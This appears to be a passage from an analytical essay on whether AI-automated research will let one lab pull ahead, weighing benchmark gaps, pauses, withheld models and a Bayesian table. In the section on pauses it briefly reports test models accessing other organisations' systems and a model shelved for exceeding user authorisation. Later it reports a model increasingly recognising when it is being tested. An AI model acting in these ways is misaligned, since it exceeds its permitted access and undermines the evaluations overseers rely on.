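The year 2026 is a better test because AI did much more of the research. Between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026, the gap between the top two companies on the ECI shrank from 2.0 points to 0.8, the third company stayed about five points behind, and the fourth moved closer. The simplest reading is that the gap between firms did not widen.

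That reading leaves out a change in the order. A small gap can mean that two firms are improving at the same rate, or that a faster one is in the middle of passing a slower one. Anthropic was 5.1 points behind OpenAI at the end of 2025 and 0.8 ahead by mid-August 2026, a gain of 5.9 points in seven and a half months. If it kept gaining at that rate, it would be about ten points ahead a year later.

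There are good reasons not to extend that line. The score of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model at the time, has an uncertainty range more than six points wide. A follower can also gain quickly by learning what the leader already knows, but it loses that advantage once it takes the lead. OpenAI has also released new flagship models since August. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the latest, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

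Other autumn figures also show the top models close together. In October, the five best models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scored between 54 and 58, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, although one company can have several models in the top five. The best models from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, scored 25 and 26. The gap between established developers and newcomers looks harder to close, but the cost of computing power could explain it without any self-improvement.

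The test is also weaker than it looks from the automation figures, because research takes time to show up in a released model. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% in August. Fable 5 came out in June after months of research and training, so people led nearly all the work behind it. Models released in 2027 will be better evidence of what happened in the summer of 2026.

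People were still in charge of AI development in the autumn. In his statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more of it, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its own successor. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. Close competition under weak recursion is some evidence that gains spread between firms, but it can't show whether they would still spread under strong recursion.

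### Pauses and withheld models

The leading laboratories also held themselves back in 2026. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. The company also paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg reported that by mid-November it had only recently resumed, after cutting the models off from the internet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

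The frontier has recently advanced at a pace of 14 ECI points a year, or about 2.3 points every two months, which is almost three times the gap between the top two companies in August. A two-month pause could bring a leader level with its rival, or make it look as if the leader had pulled away from a follower that paused. Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't know how much research continued during the pause.

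The pauses are some evidence about how far a leader can pull ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace after test versions of their models accessed other organisations' systems. The developer with the most capable agents is likely to meet such problems first, and may have to stop while its followers keep going. If that happens with each new generation, safety problems will regularly limit the lead. But a follower that reaches the same capability may have to stop too, unless it has learned from the leader's solution or ignores the danger.

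Unreleased models are a larger source of uncertainty. According to The Indian Express, METR's assessment covered three Anthropic models that the company had not released, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October. By early November, the first had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months. At its measured pace, the frontier advances 3.5 points in that time, again much more than the measured gap. But OpenAI had also trained at least one model it didn't release, and nobody outside the two companies can compare their unreleased models.

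The record contains one partial check for a hidden lead. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, Fable 5 took first place by less than a point. This suggests that Anthropic either had no large lead in April or had lost most of it by the time the public could measure it, but the evidence is only suggestive because Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models.

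The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do. That would put the companies further ahead of their customers than the benchmark scores imply, but it wouldn't put one company ahead of another that does the same.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes its results harder to trust. METR has studied the pace of research in depth at only one company, so there is no comparable figure for a rival.

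### What would favour each side

The observations below are a better test than the gap on a single date, which release timing can change by several points. They are especially informative if they hold over several generations of models.

| What to watch | Would favour a single winner | Would favour continued convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals need to match a record-holding model | More than a year, for several models in a row | Still three to eight months |
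| The firm with the most automated research | Keeps improving faster than its rivals after taking the lead | Slows to their pace once it is in front |
| Models that a firm had withheld | Score far above rivals' newest models on release | Score about the same |
| A leader stops selling its best model | Rivals slow down | Rivals keep their pace |
| Firms with similar computing power | Move apart | Stay close |

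The last row separates self-improvement from spending. Hyperdimensional cites some sceptics who say that Anthropic's capabilities are growing because its spending on computing power is growing even faster. If they are right, a richer firm could pull away without a strong self-improvement loop. The new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies could also widen the gap between the two countries for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

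Supporters of the open-ended claim can answer the objection that they keep postponing it by naming a date. Benjamin Todd, a researcher also quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If he is right, some of the models released in 2028 will be the first built mostly by AI. The table continues the invented example on that schedule and assumes that the leading firms stay close every year.

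| Period of convergence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
| 2026 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 25% |
| 2027 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 16% |
| 2028 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 5% |

Convergence becomes stronger evidence against the argument each year, because it is harder to reconcile with a single winner as AI takes over the research. If automation arrives later than Todd's extrapolation suggests, the lower chances in the table should also move to later years. A supporter who kept t at 0.90 no matter how much of the research AI did would be giving up the claim that automation makes a leader pull away.
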